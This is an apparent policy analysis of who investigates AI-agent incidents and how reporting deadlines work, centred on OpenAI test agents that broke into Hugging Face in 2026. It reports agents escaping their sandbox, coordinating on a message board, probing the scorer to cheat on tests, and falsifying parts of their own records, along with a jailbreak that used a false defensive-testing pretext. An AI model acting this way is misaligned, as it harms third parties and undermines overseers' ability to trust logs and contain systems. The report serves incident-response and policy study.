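# Who investigates incidents involving autonomous AI, and how fast they must be reported

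## The stages between an AI incident and an official decision

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm or, under broader definitions, nearly does. Laws in the European Union and several US states now require companies to report the most serious incidents to a public authority, as older laws do for cyberattacks and faulty medical devices. Someone has to notice an incident before it can be reported, and the authority then has to read the report and act on it. Those steps can take far longer than the reporting.

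Incidents are harder to handle when they involve AI agents. An AI agent is an AI model set up to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. The company that trains the model is its developer. EU law uses "provider" for whoever places a system or model on the market, which is often the same company. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models, and US state laws define the class by the computing power used in training. An agent's operator is whoever sets it running, which may be the developer, a business customer or a criminal with a paid account.

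In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, describes this as the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models independently compromising an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish. OpenAI agents also breached an Australian Medicare portal that year.

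### Which system, whose, and on whose orders

Attribution means establishing which AI system acted, who ran it, and whether a person directed it. Containment means stopping an incident from continuing or spreading, before anyone fully knows its cause. A victim can often contain an attack alone, by blocking traffic or cancelling stolen passwords, but usually needs help to attribute it.

No one party holds all the evidence about an incident. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), the victim has the harmful requests, the accounts they came from and the network traffic, but none of these identifies the company hosting the model or the customer account behind the agent. The host has logs of every call to the model and the account that made it, but cannot see what the agent did with the answers. To link the two sets of evidence, Chocron and colleagues propose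 that an authorised body plant a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it, then ask the host to search its logs for that text within a narrow window of time. The method does not cover agents whose operators run the model on their own machines.

After finding the account, investigators still have to determine whether a person directed the harm. A misconfigured price-checking agent can overload another company's servers with traffic that may look much like an attack, even though its operator didn't intend one. An outsider can also hijack an honest operator's agent by hiding instructions in a web page, a technique called prompt injection. In that case the outsider directed the harm, not the operator. To tell such cases apart, investigators need records from inside the system. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, documentation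 of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. Much of this is sensitive, and public incident databases usually lack it because they depend on voluntary submissions.

Officials need the answers because the right response depends on them. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise at RAND, a US policy research organisation, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack of unknown origin. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The exercise is evidence that decisions depend on attribution, but it provides little evidence of how long attribution would take, because the designers chose that interval.

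Several kinds of organisation may be involved, and one organisation rarely has both the evidence and the power to act on it. The victim usually holds the first evidence and is the first to try to contain the incident. The developer holds the model's logs and can shut off access to the model. Either may hire a responder, a private firm that specialises in reconstructing intrusions. A national cyber agency, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), collects reports of attacks, warns other organisations and can offer help. An AI institute, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, has expertise in what models can do. A regulator checks whether the company obeyed the law, and a prosecutor decides whether anyone committed a crime.

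### Seven stages

An incident passes through these stages on its way to an official decision:

1. The incident starts, with the agent's first harmful or unauthorised action.
2. The organisation that would have to report it detects it, meaning that staff recognise an incident is under way or has happened.
3. The organisation classifies the incident, deciding whether it falls into a category that the law makes reportable.
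4. The organisation sends a first notice to an authority.
5. The authority receives the notice in the full sense: someone reads it, checks it and passes it to people who can act.
6. Investigators look for the cause and work on attribution.
7. An official decides what to do, which might mean issuing a public warning, ordering a company to restrict a model, sending help or doing nothing.

In real incidents, these stages can overlap or occur out of order. The victim may start investigating before it notifies anyone, and an investigation can continue for months after the first official decision.

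Even diligent monitoring can miss incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes layers of automated monitoring at AI companies: fast filters on what enters and leaves a model, slower classifiers that recheck flagged exchanges, and periodic reviews of stored logs. More monitoring produces more alerts, and people have to sort the real ones from the false. Signals are also scattered among developers, cloud companies and the businesses that build on a model, so no single organisation sees them all. The paper cites an analysis of faults in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were production faults, and the share for misbehaving agents could be quite different. In the Hugging Face case, the victim detected and stopped the attack days before OpenAI found evidence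 that its own models had escaped.

Classification can end the process. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tested a set of escalation criteria on ten real and constructed incidents and compared the criteria with existing law. They found that the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require harm to have occurred before an incident must be reported. But a developer that sees its model help someone with a biological weapon, or sees an intruder copy the model, might never learn what happened next, because the harm takes place outside its systems. By contrast, the World Health Organization's rules require a country to report even a single case of smallpox, which leaves very little to classify. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that some of the legal tests depend on facts that only an investigation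 could settle, such as whether a model was being deceptive. Reports are meant to start those investigations.

Lawmakers give less attention to the stages after the notice. One of the few time targets comes from ILR, a Luxembourg regulator, whose guide to the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity directive says that the recipient of an early warning gives feedback, which is not yet a decision, within 24 hours "where possible". Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control over an AI system should trigger an emergency response, so an official who believes a report has no rule for what to do next. The Future Society (2026), reporting on a roundtable in Athens, listed late detection and response capacity that "exists on paper only" among the main problems.

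### Adding up the delay

The total delay, T, is the time from the start of the incident to an official decision:

T = detection + classification + notification + receipt + decision

The first term is the detection delay. The notification delay covers classification and notification, from recognising an incident to telling an authority or the affected party. Investigation has no term of its own because much of it runs alongside the other stages. If officials choose to wait for part of the investigation before deciding, that time counts in the decision term.

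A legal reporting deadline limits only the middle part of the time between an incident and an official decision. It runs from a starting event, such as discovery, awareness or a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, to the first notice. It does not limit the time before the starting event or the time the recipient takes after the notice. CIRCIA, the US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, allows 72 hours from the time an organisation "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has occurred, as CISA explained when it proposed detailed rules in 2024. Some of the work of classifying the incident can therefore happen before the 72 hours begin.

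In a hypothetical case, an agent begins copying records from a company that supplies hospitals. Staff discover this 25 days (600 hours) later. They take 12 hours to conclude that the law covers the incident and another 60 to send the notice, which uses up a 72-hour deadline that began at discovery. The authority then spends 24 hours reading and checking the notice and 48 hours reaching a decision.

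| Hours | 72-hour deadline | 36-hour deadline | 72-hour deadline, detection twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| Classification | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Notification | 60 | 24 | 60 |
| Receipt | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Decision | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| **T** | **744** | **708** | **444** |

Halving the deadline saves 36 of the 744 hours, a little under 5%, while halving the detection delay saves 300 hours, or 40%. The difference is this large because detection was slow. If staff had noticed the incident after two hours, T would have been 146 hours under the longer deadline and 110 under the shorter one, about a quarter less. A shorter deadline therefore reduces T most, proportionally, for organisations that already detect incidents quickly, provided they would otherwise use all the time the law allows.

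### What the reports are for

How short a reporting deadline should be depends on how the recipient will use the report. When CISA announced its proposed rules, Alejandro Mayorkas, then the US Secretary of Homeland Security, named three uses: spotting trends, helping victims and quickly sharing information with other potential victims. The same uses apply to AI incidents, where the response also includes emergency measures against the agent as well as help for the victim.

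A warning to other organisations is most useful before the agent, or another one exploiting the same weakness, reaches its next target. It can be short and can leave out who was responsible, as long as it includes what to look for and what to block. An emergency response also requires notice while containment is still possible. The recipient must have someone available with the authority to act, and that person will want at least a provisional attribution before taking more drastic measures. Learning from the incident can wait for weeks. It requires a full account of the causes, which nobody has on the first day, and analysts can learn more by comparing many reports.

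The European Union's NIS2 directive separates swift reports from in-depth ones. Covered organisations must submit an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notification. The preamble explains that swift reports help limit the spread of an incident and let the victim seek help, while in-depth reports help draw lessons. It also cautions that reporting should not pull people away from handling the incident, which is the main drawback of a very short deadline. US rules follow a similar logic, though less by design. CISA observed that reporting rules that protect national or economic security tend to have shorter deadlines than those that protect privacy or consumers.

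Authorities may also want reports so they can hold companies to account, which can work against learning. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries and found that few try to serve both purposes, because a company that expects a fine has less reason to volunteer what went wrong. They suggest running a separate system for each. Sidhu and colleagues note that there is still no agreement on whether an AI incident report should contain enough to explain the incident or only enough to show that someone should investigate it.

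Arnold and Llerena would reserve rapid reporting for a small group of the most severe incidents. They think many others, including ones like the Hugging Face intrusion, could have a more relaxed timetable. They also suggest that where fast reporting would interfere with containment, a bare notice could come first and the details later. The bare notice seems to us the sounder half of the proposal. A relaxed timetable suits an incident that is known to be over, but a victim that has blocked an agent without learning who runs it can't know whether the same agent is active elsewhere.

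## Investigation by victims, developers and hired experts

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that it had shut an AI agent out of its systems but did not know which model the agent ran on. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) considered two possibilities, that the attacker had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or was running a freely downloadable model that had none. Neither was right, because the agents were OpenAI's, running in a test of their hacking skills with some of their safeguards switched off. No one at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face or knew on 16 July that they had.

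### What the victim could see

Hugging Face had better evidence than most victims. Besides the traces on its own servers, it had logs from an outside computer that the agents were using as a base, which its staff recovered while driving the intruders out. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's later summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The disclosure of 16 July reported more than 17,000 recorded events, though it also mentioned "tens of thousands" of automated actions. These records showed what the agents did and which passwords they took, but not whose model was choosing the actions.

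Hugging Face needed AI to read so many records quickly. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish investigating an attack from planning one. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. It says it then did in hours what would usually take days. A victim without that hardware and expertise would have had to wait for an outside firm. Hugging Face also hired forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement.

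### What the developer could see

A developer's records can show whether a person ordered the attack, which a victim's records usually can't. OpenAI had the instructions it gave each agent, a transcript of the agent's actions, and the agent's written reasoning. But the tests involved tens of thousands of agents, and nobody searches that many transcripts without a reason.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack Hugging Face had disclosed affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which takes its dates from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, lists this contact under 16 July. Either way, the two companies had been in touch for at least three days before either realised that they were investigating the same agents.

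OpenAI discovered its link to the attack on Hugging Face while investigating a separate incident. On 19 July, its monitoring detected agents attacking OpenAI's own research systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials, and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

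Chocron and colleagues want investigators to look for one distinctive item that appears in both sets of records. In this case, the credentials happened to be that item. Neither set of records was enough alone. The server name pointed Hugging Face towards OpenAI, but an outside attacker could also have hijacked that server. OpenAI had proof of misbehaving agents, but needed Hugging Face to confirm where the credentials had been used. If the agents had become inactive after 13 July, they would not have triggered the alert of 19 July, and the match might have been found much later.

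Schneier thinks there would have been an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. For five days, until OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, the public had been told nothing that ruled out a Chinese origin.

The developer's records also revealed other victims. By 28 July, OpenAI (2026) had found that its agents had used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. The agents only read data from two of those accounts and did not use them against Hugging Face, so Hugging Face's investigation would probably never have found them. OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services directly.

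### From the first warning signs to disclosure

The agents exploited software flaws to escape their test environment, then used leaked passwords and further flaws to get into Hugging Face. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, and times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents on a shared internal service, which becomes an improvised message board |
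| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; at about this time, an internal OpenAI team sees some of this activity |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the shared service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that stopping the run is not required |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator access, and take the service offline |
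| 7 July | Hacking tests resume on a rebuilt service |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and set up a new message board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents extract the first internal data from Hugging Face |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last attacker action that Hugging Face could recover; it cuts off the agents' access that day |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack, with the model and operator unknown |
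| 19 July, 12:03 | A monitoring alert at OpenAI starts a new investigation |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

OpenAI's report dates the first containment to 20 July in its introduction, but according to its list of events, responders stopped tests on the evening of 19 July. Containment was not complete on either date. OpenAI stopped all use of the main model involved on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family.

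The dates give these intervals:

| From | To | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team sees unauthorised activity (about 26 May) | Intrusion begins (11 July) | about 46 days |
| First security alert (27 June) | Intrusion begins | 14 days |
| OpenAI finds the compromise (5 July) | Tests resume (7 July) | 2 days |
| Tests resume | Intrusion begins | 4 days |
| Intrusion begins | Last recovered action (13 July) | 58 hours |
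| Intrusion begins | Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) | 5 days |
| Intrusion begins | OpenAI's alert (19 July) | 199 hours |
| Last recovered action | OpenAI's alert | 142 hours |
| OpenAI's alert | OpenAI begins stopping tests | 5.6 hours |
| Hugging Face's disclosure | Attribution (20 July) | 4 days |
| Attribution | OpenAI's public disclosure (21 July) | 1 day |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within 58 hours. The intrusion began on a Saturday, and the company later made sure that a serious signal alerts someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend slowed detection. OpenAI took 199 hours, more than three times as long, and by then the attack on Hugging Face had been over for almost six days. OpenAI told Hugging Face within a day and a half of the alert.

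That calculation counts from the first theft of Hugging Face's data. If the incident instead began when agents took over the shared service on 26 June, OpenAI's monitoring detected signs of it by the end of the next day. The on-call staff correctly traced the alert to a hacking test whose agents were using an improvised message board, but they misclassified it and let the run continue. They already had the alert when they made that decision, so a faster one would not have helped.

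Information also travelled poorly inside the company. A team had seen the message board in late May, and the on-call staff knew of it on 27 June. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders responsible for the 5 July response did not know about the board or what it meant for agents to be using one. They treated the incident as a security fault. Responders blocked the route the agents had used, withdrew the exposed credentials and restarted the tests. The agents found another route within a day.

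OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and it has changed its procedures. It now expects staff to pause an agent's activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about the agent is false. OpenAI also estimates, in hindsight, that its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

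### What the outside experts examined

Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that executives at other AI companies demanded more detail within days of OpenAI's announcement. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was conducting a thorough review with outside advisers, overseen by its board's Safety and Security Committee, and would publish what it learned.

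One of those advisers was CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity firm. OpenAI asked it to check OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done inside its own network and Hugging Face's, and of how they had affected anyone else. CrowdStrike also helped recommend security changes. OpenAI says the firm validated its key findings, but OpenAI's technical report does not set out CrowdStrike's conclusions separately, so readers cannot tell what the firm confirmed, corrected or left open. OpenAI retained CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers, an arrangement companies often use because it can keep investigators' work confidential.

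METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, examined how the agents behaved and why. Two METR staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions the investigators had agreed with the company: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything, whether they worked together, and whether the design of the test contributed.

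Hugging Face's timeline, based on what it could learn, describes a single agent trying to steal the solutions to a test. But Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) gives "thousands" of agents on the board, but the lower figure comes from the people who worked through the transcripts. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

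Nearly all the agents, and perhaps all, had started with tasks from a hacking test called ExploitGym that required them to break into a practice target using only one specified flaw. No instruction mentioned attacking another company. But once on the message board, agents received requests and assignments from one another, and may have treated these as instructions. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, reasoning that it would help the group.

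The test was part of the reason. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with an impossible task looked for ways to cheat instead. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, and only secondarily to find answers. OpenAI's report gives more weight to the search for solutions. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that are studying the scorer.

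Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one action that differed from what the record showed. The cases they found were small experiments, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to deceive the automated scorer, not human investigators. Even so, falsified records are a serious problem for anyone who relies on a developer's logs. The message archive has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to its systems that they could feasibly have deleted or edited messages. Wijk and colleagues think such tampering is unlikely but couldn't rule it out. The archive would have been easier to trust if OpenAI had noticed the attack a week sooner.

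The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. This was too much to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. For example, one agent's description of an attempt to insert malicious changes into Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the attempt was malicious. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the model was lying to them, but are not confident that they would have caught a lie.

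OpenAI also chose which records the investigators saw. For their first two visits, it gave them about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts from a much broader search, some overlapping with the first set. The investigators then traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good check, and OpenAI deserves some credit for making it possible. The investigators could not run the main model themselves, because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

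### A case in which people were in charge

Anthropic, the developer of the AI model Claude, was the first to discover a 2025 spying campaign that used the model, and its investigation found that people were directing the campaign. It described the case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude in mid-September and spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended. During that time it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it noticed the activity. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state, which had targeted about 30 organisations and broken into a few.

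Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People chose the targets, built the system that ran Claude, and told Claude that it was helping a legitimate security firm with defensive tests. They also stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack, for example to approve the move from scouting a target to breaking in. A victim would have seen a rapid series of automated actions, much as Hugging Face did. The evidence of human control was in the prompts and account activity, which Anthropic held because the attackers were using its service.

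This is why Anthropic could attribute the attack without waiting for a victim to come forward. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no developer would have had those records. But outsiders had few ways to check Anthropic's conclusion. The company investigated its own service, and its report omitted technical details, such as the attackers' network addresses, that other defenders could have compared with their own logs.

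### How independent the investigators are

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the METR and Redwood report. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note it, the company removed nothing important to their conclusions. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI did limit them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning and withhold some background on how the main model was trained and used. METR took no payment for the work but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

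On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* argued that no other industry would call the investigation independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and could refuse access next time if it disliked the result. Wijk and colleagues partly concede the point. They write that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

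The objection goes too far, since the report includes much that is unflattering to OpenAI and is open about its terms. Its scope is a bigger limitation. OpenAI set the dates as 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July as the whole period.) The agreed questions left out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and how the behaviour had arisen in training. So the advice of 27 June to let the run continue fell within the dates but outside the questions, and the only public account of it is OpenAI's. METR had wanted a broader inquiry. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in late July, just before the work at OpenAI began, METR called for companies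 to log such incidents systematically and for deeper investigation of the most serious ones, including how training had contributed, ideally by independent researchers.

Standing access would let outsiders begin work before an incident becomes public. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its examiners to leave. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions, which can still remove a lot. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

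OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. An assessor already working inside OpenAI might have seen the 27 June alert if its scope had included security alerts.

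Outside investigators also depend on staff who are willing to talk. Wijk and colleagues spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

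OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". In January, OpenAI (2026) had published a policy that protects employees' right to raise concerns, including about AI safety. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can have a legitimate rule about confidential information and still enforce it in a way that makes other staff more cautious with outsiders. Nobody outside the company can judge whether the dismissals were fair without seeing the messages. Fair or not, if they made staff more cautious, outside investigators will find it harder to get information from them.

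OpenAI has also set itself targets for telling the public when its models misbehave. It promised these targets after a separate incident in which its agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the posts for weeks and kept them hidden while dealing with the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said it had treated the Hugging Face incident as a security matter and the wiki posts as misalignment (behaviour its developers did not intend), similar to cases it had already made public. A spokesperson said the company's lawyers had not discouraged an investigation.

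The framework followed on 16 September. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI will disclose a case within six business days if it is ready to publish, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving other companies, take longer, but the article gives no figure. OpenAI may issue an early notice in such cases, but legal or security obligations can delay the details. Any employee can flag a case and, if overruled, appeal to senior leaders. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, said the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no common disclosure standard.

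An incident like the one at Hugging Face would probably belong in the slowest group, although OpenAI disclosed that one a day after making the connection. The targets are for telling the public, and are separate from any report that state law may require. The time allowed doesn't start until someone notices the behaviour, which may take months. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents the first six cases as behaviour observed in the previous six months, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October 2025. If both are right, OpenAI did not notice the October case until mid-March at the earliest. The company also decides which group a case belongs in, and therefore how long it has to disclose it.

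## CIRCIA and other deadlines for organisations that are attacked

OpenAI's disclosure targets are voluntary, but cybersecurity laws require organisations that are attacked to notify an authority, regardless of who or what carried out the attack. The broadest such US law is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. Before then, the government relied mostly on victims to report attacks voluntarily. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) attributes the change to concern after attacks such as those on the software supplier SolarWinds and the fuel pipeline operator Colonial Pipeline.

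The duty to report is not yet in force because it depends on a final rule from CISA. CISA published its proposal in April 2024, but missed the statutory deadline of October 2025 for the final rule and later targets of May and September 2026. It sent the final rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and the rule was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). Such a review can take up to 90 days (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*), which would mean 30 December, but it often takes only a few weeks (Wiley Rein, 2026, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*).

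For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, and other organisations can report voluntarily. The government has not released the text of the final rule. The statute sets the main deadlines and powers, but many of the details below come from the 2024 proposal and could change.

### Who must report, and what

The statute, in the U.S. Code's *Cyber Incident Reporting* (2022), requires a "covered entity" that "experiences" a covered cyber incident to report it. Under the proposed rule, an organisation is a covered entity if it belongs to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, health care or information technology, and either exceeds the federal size limit for a small business or meets a sector-specific criterion. These criteria bring in smaller organisations, including any hospital with at least 100 beds and any water system serving more than 3,300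 people. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) quotes an estimate of about 316,000 covered entities. Fein and colleagues note that it is still unclear whether the rule will apply to organisations or infrastructure outside the United States.

A cyber incident becomes reportable when it is "substantial", which it can be in any of four ways:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems
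- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver services
- unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised supplier, such as a cloud company

None of these depends on who the attacker was or whether anyone intended harm, so an intrusion by an AI agent counts like any other. The statute excludes events that "imminently, but not actually" endanger a system, so a company that stops an agent before it gets in does not have to report the attempt. The proposal also excludes good-faith hacking requested by the system's owner, such as an ordinary security test. OpenAI's agents were also taking part in a security test, but Hugging Face had not requested it.

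### What a victim must send, and when

A covered entity has 72 hours to report from the moment it "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred. Some companies wanted the 72 hours to start only once they had confirmed the incident, but CISA rejected this, calling reasonable belief "a much lower threshold". It expects a victim to form that belief after preliminary analysis lasting "hours, not days", and expects technical staff rather than executives to make the judgement. The lower threshold matters for AI incidents because confirming the facts can depend on another company's records.

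The statute forbids CISA to require a report earlier than 72 hours after an organisation reasonably believes an incident has occurred. The whole recovered attack on Hugging Face lasted 58 hours, which is shorter than this 72-hour period. If incidents involving AI agents call for faster notice, Congress will have to change the law.

A victim that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to report. Deciding when the 24 hours begin requires no judgement, since the victim knows when it sent the money.

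The proposed form for the first report is long. It covers the systems affected, the weaknesses exploited, the attacker's methods, the victim's defences and samples of any malicious software. It also covers who the victim thinks was responsible, on what evidence and with how much confidence. But a victim only has to provide what it knows, and CISA says it will generally accept "unknown at this time" if the victim answers in good faith. The report must also state when the victim detected the incident and when the earliest known unauthorised activity took place, from which CISA could calculate the detection delay for each incident.

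After the first report, the victim must "promptly" send any substantial new information. CISA takes this to include anything that answers a required question the victim had left blank or shows that an earlier answer was materially wrong. A victim that learns which company's agent attacked it would normally have to report it. The duty ends once the victim tells CISA that the incident is over and fully resolved. Hugging Face had removed the intruder before it knew whose it was. If it had reported the case closed on 16 July, it might have had no duty to tell CISA four days later that the agents were OpenAI's. CISA could prevent this by stating in the final rule that an incident is not resolved while the victim is still trying to identify who was behind it.

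### CISA's powers and the limits on using reports

Under the proposal, victims must keep their evidence for at least two years after their last required report. This includes logs, records of network traffic, copies of computer memory, messages exchanged with the attacker and any forensic report. Victims don't have to create records they lack. These rules protect only the victim's half of the evidence that Chocron and colleagues describe, because a developer has no duty under CIRCIA to preserve records of an attack on someone else.

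If CISA has reason to believe that a covered entity failed to report, for example because of a news story, it can ask the entity for information. If the entity does not reply adequately within 72 hours, the director of CISA can issue a subpoena. Under the proposal, the entity has seven days to appeal the subpoena. If the entity still does not comply, the Attorney General can take it to court, and a judge can punish it for contempt. The statute sets no fine for a late report. State and local governments must report but are exempt from these enforcement powers.

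CISA's subpoena power under CIRCIA applies to a covered entity that appears not to have reported an incident of its own. CISA could not use it to force a developer to hand over an agent's transcripts on the grounds that the agent had attacked another company. Emil Sayegh, who runs the security company CyberSheath, told Poireault that CIRCIA will make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority", but that seems too strong for incidents involving AI agents.

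Within 24 hours of receiving a report, CISA must make it available to the federal agencies responsible for the sector and to any others that the president or a delegate considers appropriate. An AI institute would therefore receive reports only if the president or a delegate chose to include it. If a victim uses its full 72 hours and CISA its full 24, other agencies see the report four days after the victim first believed that there was an incident. Other federal agencies that receive reports of cyber incidents must pass them to CISA within 24 hours. CISA must also check immediately whether the threat is continuing and, if so, quickly send out anonymised technical warnings. It may lack the staff for this checking, as it was still trying to fill hundreds of critical vacancies in September (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*).

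Victims that report get substantial protection. Federal, state and local governments generally may not use information obtained solely from a CIRCIA report to regulate the victim. The reports are exempt from freedom of information laws, and courts cannot admit them as evidence. Information that CISA obtains by subpoena does not get these protections, so victims have a good reason to report on time. The protections are close to the separation of learning from punishment that Wei and Heim recommend, although they cover only the report, not the underlying facts.

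CIRCIA's protections have no expiry date, unlike those of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that voluntarily share technical warnings with each other and with the government. Congress let the 2015 law lapse in the autumn of 2025 and has since extended it for short periods. If it lapsed again, companies might be more cautious about warning one another, but the CIRCIA deadlines would not change.

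### Hugging Face and OpenAI under the proposed rule

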